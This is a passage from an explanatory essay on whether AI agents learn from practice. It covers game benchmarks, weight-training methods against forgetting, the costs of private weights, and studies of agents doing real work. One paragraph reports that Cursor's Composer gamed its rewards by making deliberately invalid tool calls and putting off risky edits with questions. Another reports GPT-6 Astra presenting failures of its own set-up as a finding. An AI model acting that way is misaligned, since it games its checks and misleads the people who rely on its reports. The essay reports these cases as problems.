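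Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to test learning in general, not whether a model can find "one weird trick". That makes sense for a test, but an employer would be glad to have a worker who found such a trick. We also can't tell from a perfect score whether Astra discovered the card's power by playing or worked it out from the card's text, and only the first would be learning from practice. The scores of several other leading models did not change significantly without the card, so the older results are probably still comparable.

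Epoch AI had also paid an outside auditor, Generality Labs, to examine the test. In its July audit, Generality Labs praised the game but found that the test "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning it doesn't bring out the models' best performance. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and failed to correct contradictions. The auditor suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction, using the same compaction method for every model, and allowing many more games.

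Epoch AI declined most of this. It argues that keeping good notes and coping with compaction are part of what it wants to measure, and that models should run with the compaction their users would have. It accepts that the test probably doesn't show the upper limit of what agents can learn. Both positions are reasonable, but the choice affects scores. When Epoch AI triggered compaction earlier, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's fell by 11.9. Those changes equal about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, as much as most models' entire learning scores.

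#### From nothing to nearly human

At the time of the audit, learning scores were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October 2026, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives (almost a quarter of the game's total) with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three.

Ou later reported, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. That claim seems to conflict with Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives, though perhaps that gain depended on its particular setting. The human figures may be somewhat inflated, in which case the remaining gap between models and humans is even smaller than it looks.

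The weights stay fixed throughout this test, and an agent can keep what it learned only through notes and compaction summaries. Epoch AI has observed that more capable models write better notes and also have higher learning scores. So a frozen model can get better at a difficult, unfamiliar task by writing to itself, although Patel's saxophone analogy suggests this should hardly work. A card game is easier to explain in words than playing the saxophone, but the same is true of much office work.

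### Games with rules that defy common sense

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games for *Learn2Play Bench* and tested some of the newer models on them. Many of the games' hidden rules contradict what a model would expect. In one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work achieves nothing. Agents played the five hardest games ten times and the others five times, in three separate trials.

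College students played the same games, with 21 to 30 of them on each. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is the proven maximum for most games and an estimate for the others. Improvement here means the average of the last few plays minus the average of the first few:

| Player | Best play | Average play | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
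| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Except in the first row, the models ran in a harness called OpenCode.

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best humans reached higher peaks than any agent. That comparison favours the humans, because it picks the best of more than 20 students for each game after the fact and compares them with an agent's average over three trials. The average student scored far below the leading agents and improved less than half as much. But the students, unlike the agents, could not write programs to help them, and some stopped experimenting in later rounds. A motivated professional would probably fall between the average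 and the best students.

Li and colleagues also ran three models with their memory wiped between plays. Without memory, Opus 5's scores fell by 5.1 points from early to late plays, and those of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, rose by only 0.3, so the games did not simply get easier. These runs also allow a calculation of gain, which compares scores with and without memory rather than early and late plays. Opus 5 averaged 48.2 with its full history in context and 36.6 without memory, a gain of 11.6 points, or 18% normalised. Kimi K3's normalised gain was 24%. Both are similar to the better results in *Continual Learning Bench*, although they come from newer models in a plain set-up. Opus 5 averaged more in OpenCode and more again in Claude Code, but neither harness was tested without memory, so nobody knows how much of that extra performance is learning.

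After one failed combination in a game about combining gems, Opus 5 concluded that it should "never combine tier-3 gems" and then repeated a plan worth 426 points when 791 were possible. In the games that stay the same from one play to the next, agents repeated more of their previous actions than the three best students did. After a worse result, those students set a new personal best on the next play in 13 of 39 cases, compared with 52 of 238 for agents using Opus 5. The samples are small, but the results fit the lack of exploration that Epoch AI saw in the board game.

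Half of the games change their details between plays but keep the same rule, which shows whether an agent has learned the rule or only the answer. In one of them, the player chooses dishes for a king with fixed but unknown tastes, and the menu changes every time. GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu, while Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted and worked out that sourness did not matter. Across these games, Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per play when the details stayed the same and by 2.2 when they changed. Opus 5's improvement fell less, from 4.1 to 3.5. Much of what a weaker model seems to learn may therefore not help it with the next customer's case.

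### From a week of practice to months in a job

Gains from practice rose over 2026, steeply on EBR-bench but less clearly elsewhere. In Learn2Play Bench, improvement rose from 14.5 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 23.8 with GPT-6 Astra, but only from 21.3 to 23.0 between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on another set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. That comparison covers only the levels Astra completed, and it concerns learning within an environment, not from one working day to the next. No one has yet measured gains from practice on a series of office tasks across successive generations of models.

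Even a perfect result on these tests would show learning over only a short period. Ten playthroughs of *Earthborne Rangers* would take a person 20 to 40 hours, or about one working week, and each series in *Continual Learning Bench* has between 12 and 120 tasks. Learning is fastest at the start. The clerk filling in customs forms would more than halve the time per form by the tenth, and a test that stopped there would miss the slower improvement that follows. The support agents in Brynjolfsson's study were still improving after several months.

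It is unknown whether AI agents also keep improving. Epoch AI tried 18 playthroughs instead of ten, but stopped in September because the extra games made little difference. The models that learn best from practice came later, so the experiment would be worth repeating.

Another difference is that every game ends with an accurate score, and the player can often see which move went wrong. An instance that prepares the port authority's invoices may get feedback late or not at all. None of these tests measures how well an agent learns when nobody tells it that it failed, though people pick up much of their local knowledge that way.

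An agent's history also fits in its context window more easily in a short test. Keeping the full history was among the best methods in *Continual Learning Bench*, but after months of work an agent would have to search, select from and rewrite its history, and lessons get lost in those steps. EBR-bench is more realistic in this respect because agents go through compaction several times in each game.

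In other ways the tests are harder than a job. They use obscure games and strange, invented rules so that training would not help. A model that starts work at an accounting firm already knows accounting, so it has less to learn and a modest gain may be enough. Firms can also improve the harness without changing the model. In Learn2Play Bench, a better harness raised Opus 5's improvement from 21.3 to 27.1 points.

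A direct test would be to give two copies of an agent the same three months of work at one firm and wipe one copy's memory every night. This would be expensive, and someone would have to grade the work without knowing which copy did it. But the difference between the copies' work in the third month would be much better evidence about on-the-job learning than any board game result.

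## Can a deployed model's weights be updated from its work?

The agents that got better at those games did so by rereading their own notes and history, while their weights stayed frozen. A company could instead train the model's weights on its work, which is closer to what happens in a new employee's brain. In small experiments, this has taught models things that notes did not. But training on a day's work is much harder than saving a note about it.

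### Why a day's work makes poor training data

Suppose the engineering firm trains its invoicing model every night on that day's transcripts. These might contain ten invoices and one correction about purchase order numbers, but training usually needs many varied examples of the same point. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The model then answered only 9% of questions about them fully correctly. To reach 80%, they had to train it on about five times as much text, made up of questions and answers about the articles.

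The firm would also have no reliable record of which work was right, because the bookkeeper may still fix mistakes without telling the instance. Training that counts her silence as approval would then make the model more likely to leave off the purchase order number again. If she complains, the firm still has to work out which of the instance's many steps caused the problem.

The training can also damage abilities unrelated to invoices. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and a model with only two weights is enough to show how it happens.

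### How new training overwrites old

Suppose a tiny model predicts how many days a client will take to pay. It adds a weight *a* if the client is a public body and a weight *b* if the invoice is large. Both weights start at zero.

The model first learns that large invoices to public bodies take 60 days. Its prediction is *a* + *b*, and both weights contribute equally to the error, so training raises them together until each reaches 30.

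The second task covers small invoices to public bodies, which take 20 days. The model's prediction for these is just *a*, which is 10 days too high. Training lowers *a* to 20 and leaves *b* alone, because no invoice in this task is large. The model is now right about small invoices, but its prediction for large ones has dropped from 60 days to 20 + 30 = 50. It has partly forgotten the first task, although nothing in the second contradicted it.

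The weights *a* = 20 and *b* = 40 would fit both tasks, and training on a mixture of the two would find them. So one remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. But the set of old examples keeps growing, and a firm that rents a model does not have the data its developer trained it on. Another remedy is to give the new lesson its own weight. If the model could add a weight *c* for small invoices only, setting *c* to −10 would fit the second task without changing *a* or *b*. In a real model, with billions of weights that each serve many purposes, it is hard to tell which ones training can safely change for a new lesson.

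### Changing fewer weights

A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights as they are and adds a small correction. If W is one of the model's matrices, with *d* rows and *d* columns of weights, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *d* columns. Training changes only A and B. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, W contains about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. While it is attached, though, the correction affects everything the model does, so an adapted model can still forget.

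Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured how much a small model forgets when it is trained on new facts. They taught it 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights and by 71% when they trained an adapter.

With their own method, the score fell by only 11%, and the model learned as much. They used a model in which one layer looks things up in a memory of a million slots, and each token uses only a small number of them. For each new fact, they updated only the 500 slots that it used most heavily compared with ordinary text. The comparison helps avoid slots that do general work, such as handling grammar, because changing those causes more forgetting. The method comes close to giving each lesson its own *c*.

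Their model had 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and included the memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports that adding such layers to an already trained model also works with little forgetting, while training all the weights severely damaged the model's reasoning. In both studies, however, the models mainly learned facts, which written notes already handle well.

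### Training on the model's own attempts

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce correct answers that someone else wrote. On-policy reinforcement learning trains it on scored answers that it wrote itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the two methods did about equally well on a new task, but that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. Their explanation is that a task usually has many solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to settle on one close to the model's original behaviour because it strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time. Copying someone else's answers can move the model far from that behaviour. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the distance a model had moved from its original behaviour accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in these experiments.

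Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, which an office often can't supply. Self-distillation, the method that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues propose, needs only an example of the work done well. The same model serves as both teacher and student. Suppose the task *x* is to write the port authority's invoice, and *c* is a correct invoice from the bookkeeper. The teacher is given both, and the student is given only the task. The student writes an answer *y*, and training moves its predictions, π(y | x), towards the teacher's, π(y | x, c). Enough training should turn what the teacher learns in context into a lasting change in the weights, so that the student behaves as if it had been given the example.

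Shenfeld and colleagues tested self-distillation on chemistry questions, using a model with about 7 billion weights. Before training, the model scored 32.1% on the questions and averaged 65.5% on six tests of its earlier abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the chemistry score to 66.2% but cut the average on the other tests to 53.4%. Much of the loss was in following instructions, where the score fell from 74.3% to 35.3%. Self-distillation raised the chemistry score to 70.2% and kept the average on the other tests at 64.5%. When the researchers used self-distillation to teach one model three skills in a row, it kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost each skill when training on the next began.

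On the articles about natural disasters, the model trained with self-distillation got 89% of answers fully right, while the original model got 91% when it had the right article in its context window. For facts, then, the training did no better than a good note that the model can find. The method also takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and it works poorly on small models that can't learn much from an example in context. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) develops a version for reinforcement learning and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting than GRPO, a standard method, achieves.

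Results from longer sequences of tasks are less encouraging. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model in turn on medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts.

| Training method | Average just after learning each task | Average on all five at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
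| Reinforcement learning (GSPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with protected weights (CPO) | 69.7% | 67.3% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than the one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, but it still lost 14 points. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies made reinforcement learning look safer because they used a narrow range of tasks or old datasets, which may have been in the model's original training data. They also point out that a model can stay close to its old behaviour on the new task while drifting on earlier ones. This happened in the payment example, where nothing in the data on small invoices kept the prediction for large ones from changing.

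One method, CPO, records which weights moved most while the model learned each task and penalises later training for moving them again. It needs no data from earlier tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped, so the choice of weights matters. But the list of protected weights grows with every task. The model could still learn well after five tasks, but after several hundred it might run short of weights that are free to change.

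### Training while reading

In test-time training, a model trains on a text as it reads it. After predicting each token, it compares the prediction with the token that actually comes next and adjusts its weights:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Here ℓₜ is the error on token *t*, ∇ℓₜ is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the error fastest, and η sets the size of the step. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) starts from this rule. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) applies a similar idea to the user's prompt, and stores what it learns in "fast weights" before the model begins its answer. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next word.

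This bears on Byrnes's argument about the linear algebra textbook, because a model that trained as it read would reach the chapter on eigenvectors with different weights from those it started with. But the new weights last no longer than the context window unless something saves them. A model can also get better at predicting what the bookkeeper will write without getting better at handling invoices.

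*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a design in which different parts of a model update at different speeds. Some weights can adapt to the current text while others change slowly and store what the model needs for longer. A model built this way, called Hope, improved at continual learning and at reasoning over long texts. The paper treats forgetting as a natural result of compression, because a network of limited size has to lose some old information to store new information. On that view, the aim should be to forget the right things, as people mostly do.

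### How often real systems update

For most users, a model's weights change only when its developer releases a new version, which happens every few months. This is a slow form of learning, because the developer can train the new version on tasks the old one got wrong. A finished model can also take months to reach customers. According to Patel's August essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June.

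*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor can update Composer, the model in its code editor, every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version to check that nothing has got significantly worse, and releases it. When Cursor compared versions on live users, the training raised the rate at which the model's edits stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied replies from users by 3.13%.

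This is real learning from deployment, but the figures support Javed's complaint that a single user has little influence on it. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a very large batch. A user whose sessions total two million tokens supplies at most 0.2% of a cycle that uses a billion or more tokens. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations.

Composer also learned unwanted behaviors. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. An office might not notice such problems as quickly. For example, an invoicing model penalized only for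 rejected invoices could learn to pass every difficult one to the bookkeeper.

In *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that learns from a single deployment while it is running. The prototype stores each of the agent's attempts with a score, trains an adapter on them in the background, and loads the updated adapter without stopping the agent. Because one deployment produces little data, it reuses each attempt in many updates before discarding it. With one of the training methods, reusing attempts for up to 25 updates helped, but keeping them for 50 made training collapse, because by then the model had changed too much from the version that produced them.

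They tested it on 100 scenarios in which a model must follow a set of complex rules while another model tries to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapts as the defender improves. The defender succeeded 27.2% of the time without any learning, 24.1% with examples from earlier scenarios in its context window, and 75.2% with self-distillation training. The trained model also lost less of what it had learned on earlier scenarios, at 4.2 points against 8.9.

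These are large differences from very little experience, but the test suited the method because an automatic checker scored every attempt and all the scenarios involved one kind of task. The model had 8 billion weights, and a stronger model might have made better use of the examples in context. Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only within the same task, so the result does not show whether the model got worse at other tasks.

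### Notes and weights on the same test

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests both notes and weight training on the same long series of ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples and use it to turn one coloured grid into another. The rules need no specialist knowledge.

The agent can submit an answer, and it finds out only whether the answer is right. It can also ask for a demonstration, which is another grid with its solution. Each wrong answer and each demonstration uses one point of a 16-point budget, with up to eight of each, and failing the puzzle uses all 16. An agent that asks for three demonstrations and makes one mistake before succeeding uses four points, or 25% of its budget. An agent that already knows the rule can answer at once and use no points.

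The series has 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, always with a new grid, so remembering an old answer doesn't help. About four rules are in use at a time. A rule typically appears in a burst of about three puzzles, then doesn't appear again for about 30. New rules keep being added during the first half of the series.

Afterwards, the researchers freeze the agent and give it two tests of 100 puzzles. One uses the 25 familiar rules with new grids, and the other uses 100 rules the agent has not met in the series. They compare each agent with a "reset", which is the same agent with its memory or training wiped before every puzzle. If U₀ is the average budget the reset uses and U is the average the learner uses, the share saved is

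S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

This is similar to the gain in *Continual Learning Bench*, but it measures how much cheaper success became. The main runs used two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash:

| Learner | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen with notes by GLM, both given expert guidance | 34% | −5% |
| Qwen with trained weights | 57% | 29% |
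| GLM with its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM with its own notes and expert guidance | 74% | 7% |

The expert guidance was to write a short program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, save it and reuse it. With this guidance, GLM's notes worked very well on familiar rules. But none of the savings from notes on unseen rules, including the 7% saving, was distinguishable from zero. The commercial model GPT-6 Luna gave the same result in three different harnesses.

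A saved program for one rule does not solve another, but the rules share many building blocks, such as moving objects or filling in cells, which an agent could in principle have collected. GLM did not, even when the researchers told it to. They then gave it the 131 functions used to build the puzzles in the series. It used them on fewer than one puzzle in ten and still saved nothing on unseen rules.

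#### What the training added

To train Qwen, the researchers had GLM write its own reply to each situation Qwen had reached. Between puzzles, they trained an adapter on these replies, including those from all earlier puzzles. By the end there were about 21,000 replies, containing 162 times as much text as Qwen's context window could hold.

On unseen rules, Qwen's use of the budget fell from 84.7% to 60.4%, a saving of 29%. It solved about 49 of the 100 puzzles, compared with 19 before training. Part of what it learned was how to use its tools, since untrained Qwen operated the harness so badly that it solved more puzzles without one. Just telling untrained Qwen the playing rules that GLM had followed saved 9%. But even with those rules, it solved only 22 to 33 puzzles on each run through the test, while the trained model solved 47 to 52, so most of the improvement came from the training.

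Lenton and colleagues also let one system serve several users at once, each with 25 rules of their own. The saving on unseen rules rose from 29% with one user to 40% with two, but was 39% with four. They suspected the training was stopping too early to use all the extra data. Retraining from scratch on all the data from four users raised the saving to 46%, but doing so with two users' data made no real difference. More users provided both more data and more variety, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Either way, experience from one user's puzzles helped with puzzles no user had seen, which matters for whether many copies could share what they learn.

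The trained model showed no measurable forgetting of rules it hadn't practised for a long time, as one would expect, because its training went back over every earlier puzzle. A firm with years of transcripts might not be able to afford to retrain on all of them.

The main reason for caution is that the experiment passed ability from a stronger model, GLM, to a weaker one, Qwen, and the strongest models have no such teacher. GLM solved about 96 of the 100 unseen puzzles without any memory, so an employer would do better to use GLM than to train Qwen. When the researchers trained Qwen on whether its own answers succeeded, it stopped improving after a few early wins. A form of self-distillation in which Qwen saw GLM's move left it playing worse than before. *CLaaS* shows that a small model can learn without a teacher, but only on one narrow task.

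A new puzzle also resembles an old one more closely than one office's work resembles another's. The study shows that training can build a general skill that the same model did not get from notes. It does not test whether training can teach the knowledge of a particular workplace that makes a long-serving employee valuable. Many current models also already have the general skills that Qwen lacked.

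### What private weights would cost

Training Qwen on one user's 200 puzzles took 263 hours of GPU time, which cost $1,182, and GLM's replies cost another $71. That is about $6 per puzzle, not including the cost of running the model. A less wasteful schedule would probably be much cheaper, because 152 of the 177 training rounds left the adapter unchanged. But the cost is still far above the few dollars that would make it worth training a model on one laboratory's slides.

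Running the trained model could cost even more. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. Providers process many customers' requests together because one fetch can serve thousands of sessions that use the same weights. A customer with private weights can't share the fetch with anyone else.

In his August essay, Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, makes full use of its hardware only when more than 2,400 sequences are running on the same weights. A person using private weights alone might need at least 100 times as much computing power for the same work. If an instance costs $5 a day on shared weights, it would then cost $500 a day on private ones, or $125,000 over 250 working days, which is enough to hire a person. A company that runs thousands of sessions at once could use its hardware fully with its own weights and avoid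 the extra cost, so Patel expects private weights to favour large organisations.

Storage is a problem too. Composer 2.5, a later version of Cursor's model, has 1.04 trillion weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. At one byte per weight, each private copy would take about a terabyte.

Patel's estimate assumes that learning how a company works requires changes to all the weights, and he makes an exception for low-rank adapters. With adapters, all customers can share the original weights, and the provider adds a small correction for each one. For the matrix described earlier, each customer's correction is 0.8% of the whole, so being unable to batch that part matters much less. Both *CLaaS* and *Continual-ARC* trained adapters, and the server in *Continual-ARC* could run the original model and all its adapters side by side.

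However, adapters have less room for new knowledge. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with adapters forgot less than fully fine-tuned models but also learned less. An adapter that can hold one client's invoice rules may be too small for everything a bookkeeper learns in ten years.

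## How well do AI agents do real work without this kind of learning?

Most companies use agents that run on the same frozen model everyone else uses. If Patel is right, these agents can do many tasks but cannot hold down a job. Results from real work can test this, although an agent may fail for reasons other than a lack of experience. It may have lacked general skill, or information that a new colleague would get on the first morning.

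### Tasks that take a skilled person days

METR measures how long a task an AI agent can manage. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. If the expert needs time t, the agent's chance of success is about

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's "time horizon". When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time.

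The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it was up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). If β is 1, an agent with this horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take an expert just under seven hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

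The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On that basis, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

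Even 12 hours is a lot of work for a model that has never seen the task before, so missing experience does not stop agents from doing long tasks. But METR's comparison times came from skilled outsiders who had not seen the tasks either. An insider might be faster, although a fixed delay, like the extra hour or so METR's contractors spent on unfamiliar code, would hardly matter in a 27-hour task.

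METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of them useful. Missing experience could explain this, because METR's staff know what they have already tried and what they need next. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. Missing experience is a poor explanation for that result, because judging an argument doesn't require having worked at METR, and a model that remembered all its time there might do no better.

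### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers give agents real work from their own projects, which depends on private code and past decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

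These numbers suggest that a worker who never learns on the job can still be quite useful in a particular workplace. The researchers also treat AI agents as valuable. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

However, the researchers choose what to delegate. Someone who has worked with agents for months knows which tasks they tend to fail at and doesn't delegate them, so the 46% reflects a good deal of human experience. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so better choices of tasks may explain part of the rise.

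The differences between types of task show how large that effect could be. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving inference code (the software that serves a finished model to users). Suppose those rates had never changed, and researchers at first delegated only inference code. If they then switched 39% of the tasks to monitoring, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Agents probably did improve a great deal over those months, but the overall rate alone can't show by how much.

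The gap between 79% on training runs and 25% on inference code is more informative, because the agents had equally little experience at OpenAI in both kinds of work. Either that lack of experience matters much more for inference code, or something else makes inference code harder, and both are plausible. A training run produces a stream of measurements, and many of the warning signs are the same at any company. Inference code has to fit a large private system whose parts depend on one another, the kind of codebase Byrnes expects frozen models to struggle with. But the engineering is also difficult, and an experienced programmer from outside might fail at much of it too. OpenAI could test the two explanations by giving agents thorough notes from the engineers who maintain that code and seeing how far the 25% rises.

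Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimates, partly from Claude's own ratings, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

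### Work judged by an employee's standard

Epoch AI set a harder test by grading agents as it would grade its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October 2026. Six models each attempted 11 tasks from the organisation's work, including graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

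The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The test measures how well agents work on their first day. The results look like strong support for Patel, since the agents had a newcomer's knowledge and fell short of an established employee's standard, but a human newcomer might well have failed too. An editor at Epoch AI would return the human's first report with comments, and the fifth would be better. The agents got no comments and no chance to write more reports. A firm would get roughly this first-day performance every day from an agent that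 retains nothing between tasks, but the test understates what an agent with a well-kept set of notes can do.

The mistakes give a better sense of what the models lacked. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. Astra allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Any careful researcher would have suspected the set-up, even without having worked at Epoch AI. In November, models also reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. More time at the organisation might have helped a little with picking out findings, because its staff know what their readers care about.

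The graphic design task is a closer test of local knowledge. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style in its context window and still produced a cluttered graph, while a staff designer made a clean and simple one. The model didn't pick up the pattern from the examples, so keeping them in a memory store for six months would not have solved the problem.

Models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This may be the most serious fault for on-the-job learning, because an agent that cannot see why a colleague's chart is better cannot write a useful note about it, so someone would have to tell it each time.

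A comparison of the two rounds suggests that limited general ability accounts for much of the shortfall. The average score rose by 17 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, in about a month. Both models were new to Epoch AI, so if the tasks and grading were comparable, none of that gain came from experience working there. A firm may gain more by waiting for the next release than by keeping careful notes for months, at least while new models come out this often. But a new version doesn't always score higher, as GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra.

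The finding that no model passed any task may also understate what agents can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops each task once agents can do it, agents will always fail the tasks that remain. The employee standard is also all or nothing, so an output that meets 82% of the criteria still goes back for correction, but fixing it may take a person much less time than starting from scratch.

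### Experienced developers in their own code

A METR trial from early 2025 is the best-known evidence that agents lack what long-serving people know. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who had worked on their repositories for an average of five years. The repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Each developer listed real issues and predicted how long they would take, and each issue was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The trial covered 246 tasks, and most of the AI use was through Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

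Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues found evidence that five features of the setting contributed. Two concern experience: the developers knew their repositories very well, and the repositories depended on knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer said the model didn't know that a particular line was needed for an odd case of backwards compatibility, and that this kind of context was very hard to give it. A developer with five years in the code often knew the fix already, so explaining the task to the model and checking the result could take longer than making the fix.

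The other three features were the size and complexity of the repositories, the unreliability of the models and the developers' excessive optimism about AI. Their optimism matters because they were free to ignore the tools, so part of the 19% reflects their misjudgement of when AI would help. The trial also measured people working with AI rather than an agent doing the task alone.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. Many developers also withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that METR called the new data "very weak evidence".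 If the change is real, it happened without the models gaining any experience of these repositories, while the developers had gained another year of it. Better models, and harnesses that read more of the code, would then have made up for some of the knowledge that earlier tools lacked.

A lack of local knowledge may still cause problems later in the process. *Vibe Coding* cites data from May 2026 on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. One interpretation is that experienced colleagues now have to catch the mistakes of AI agents that don't know the system. Another is that people accept more code than they have time to read, which giving the agents a long memory would not fix.

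### A shop that ran for months

In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, run with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, managed the shop for about a month. It chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, and it could keep notes.

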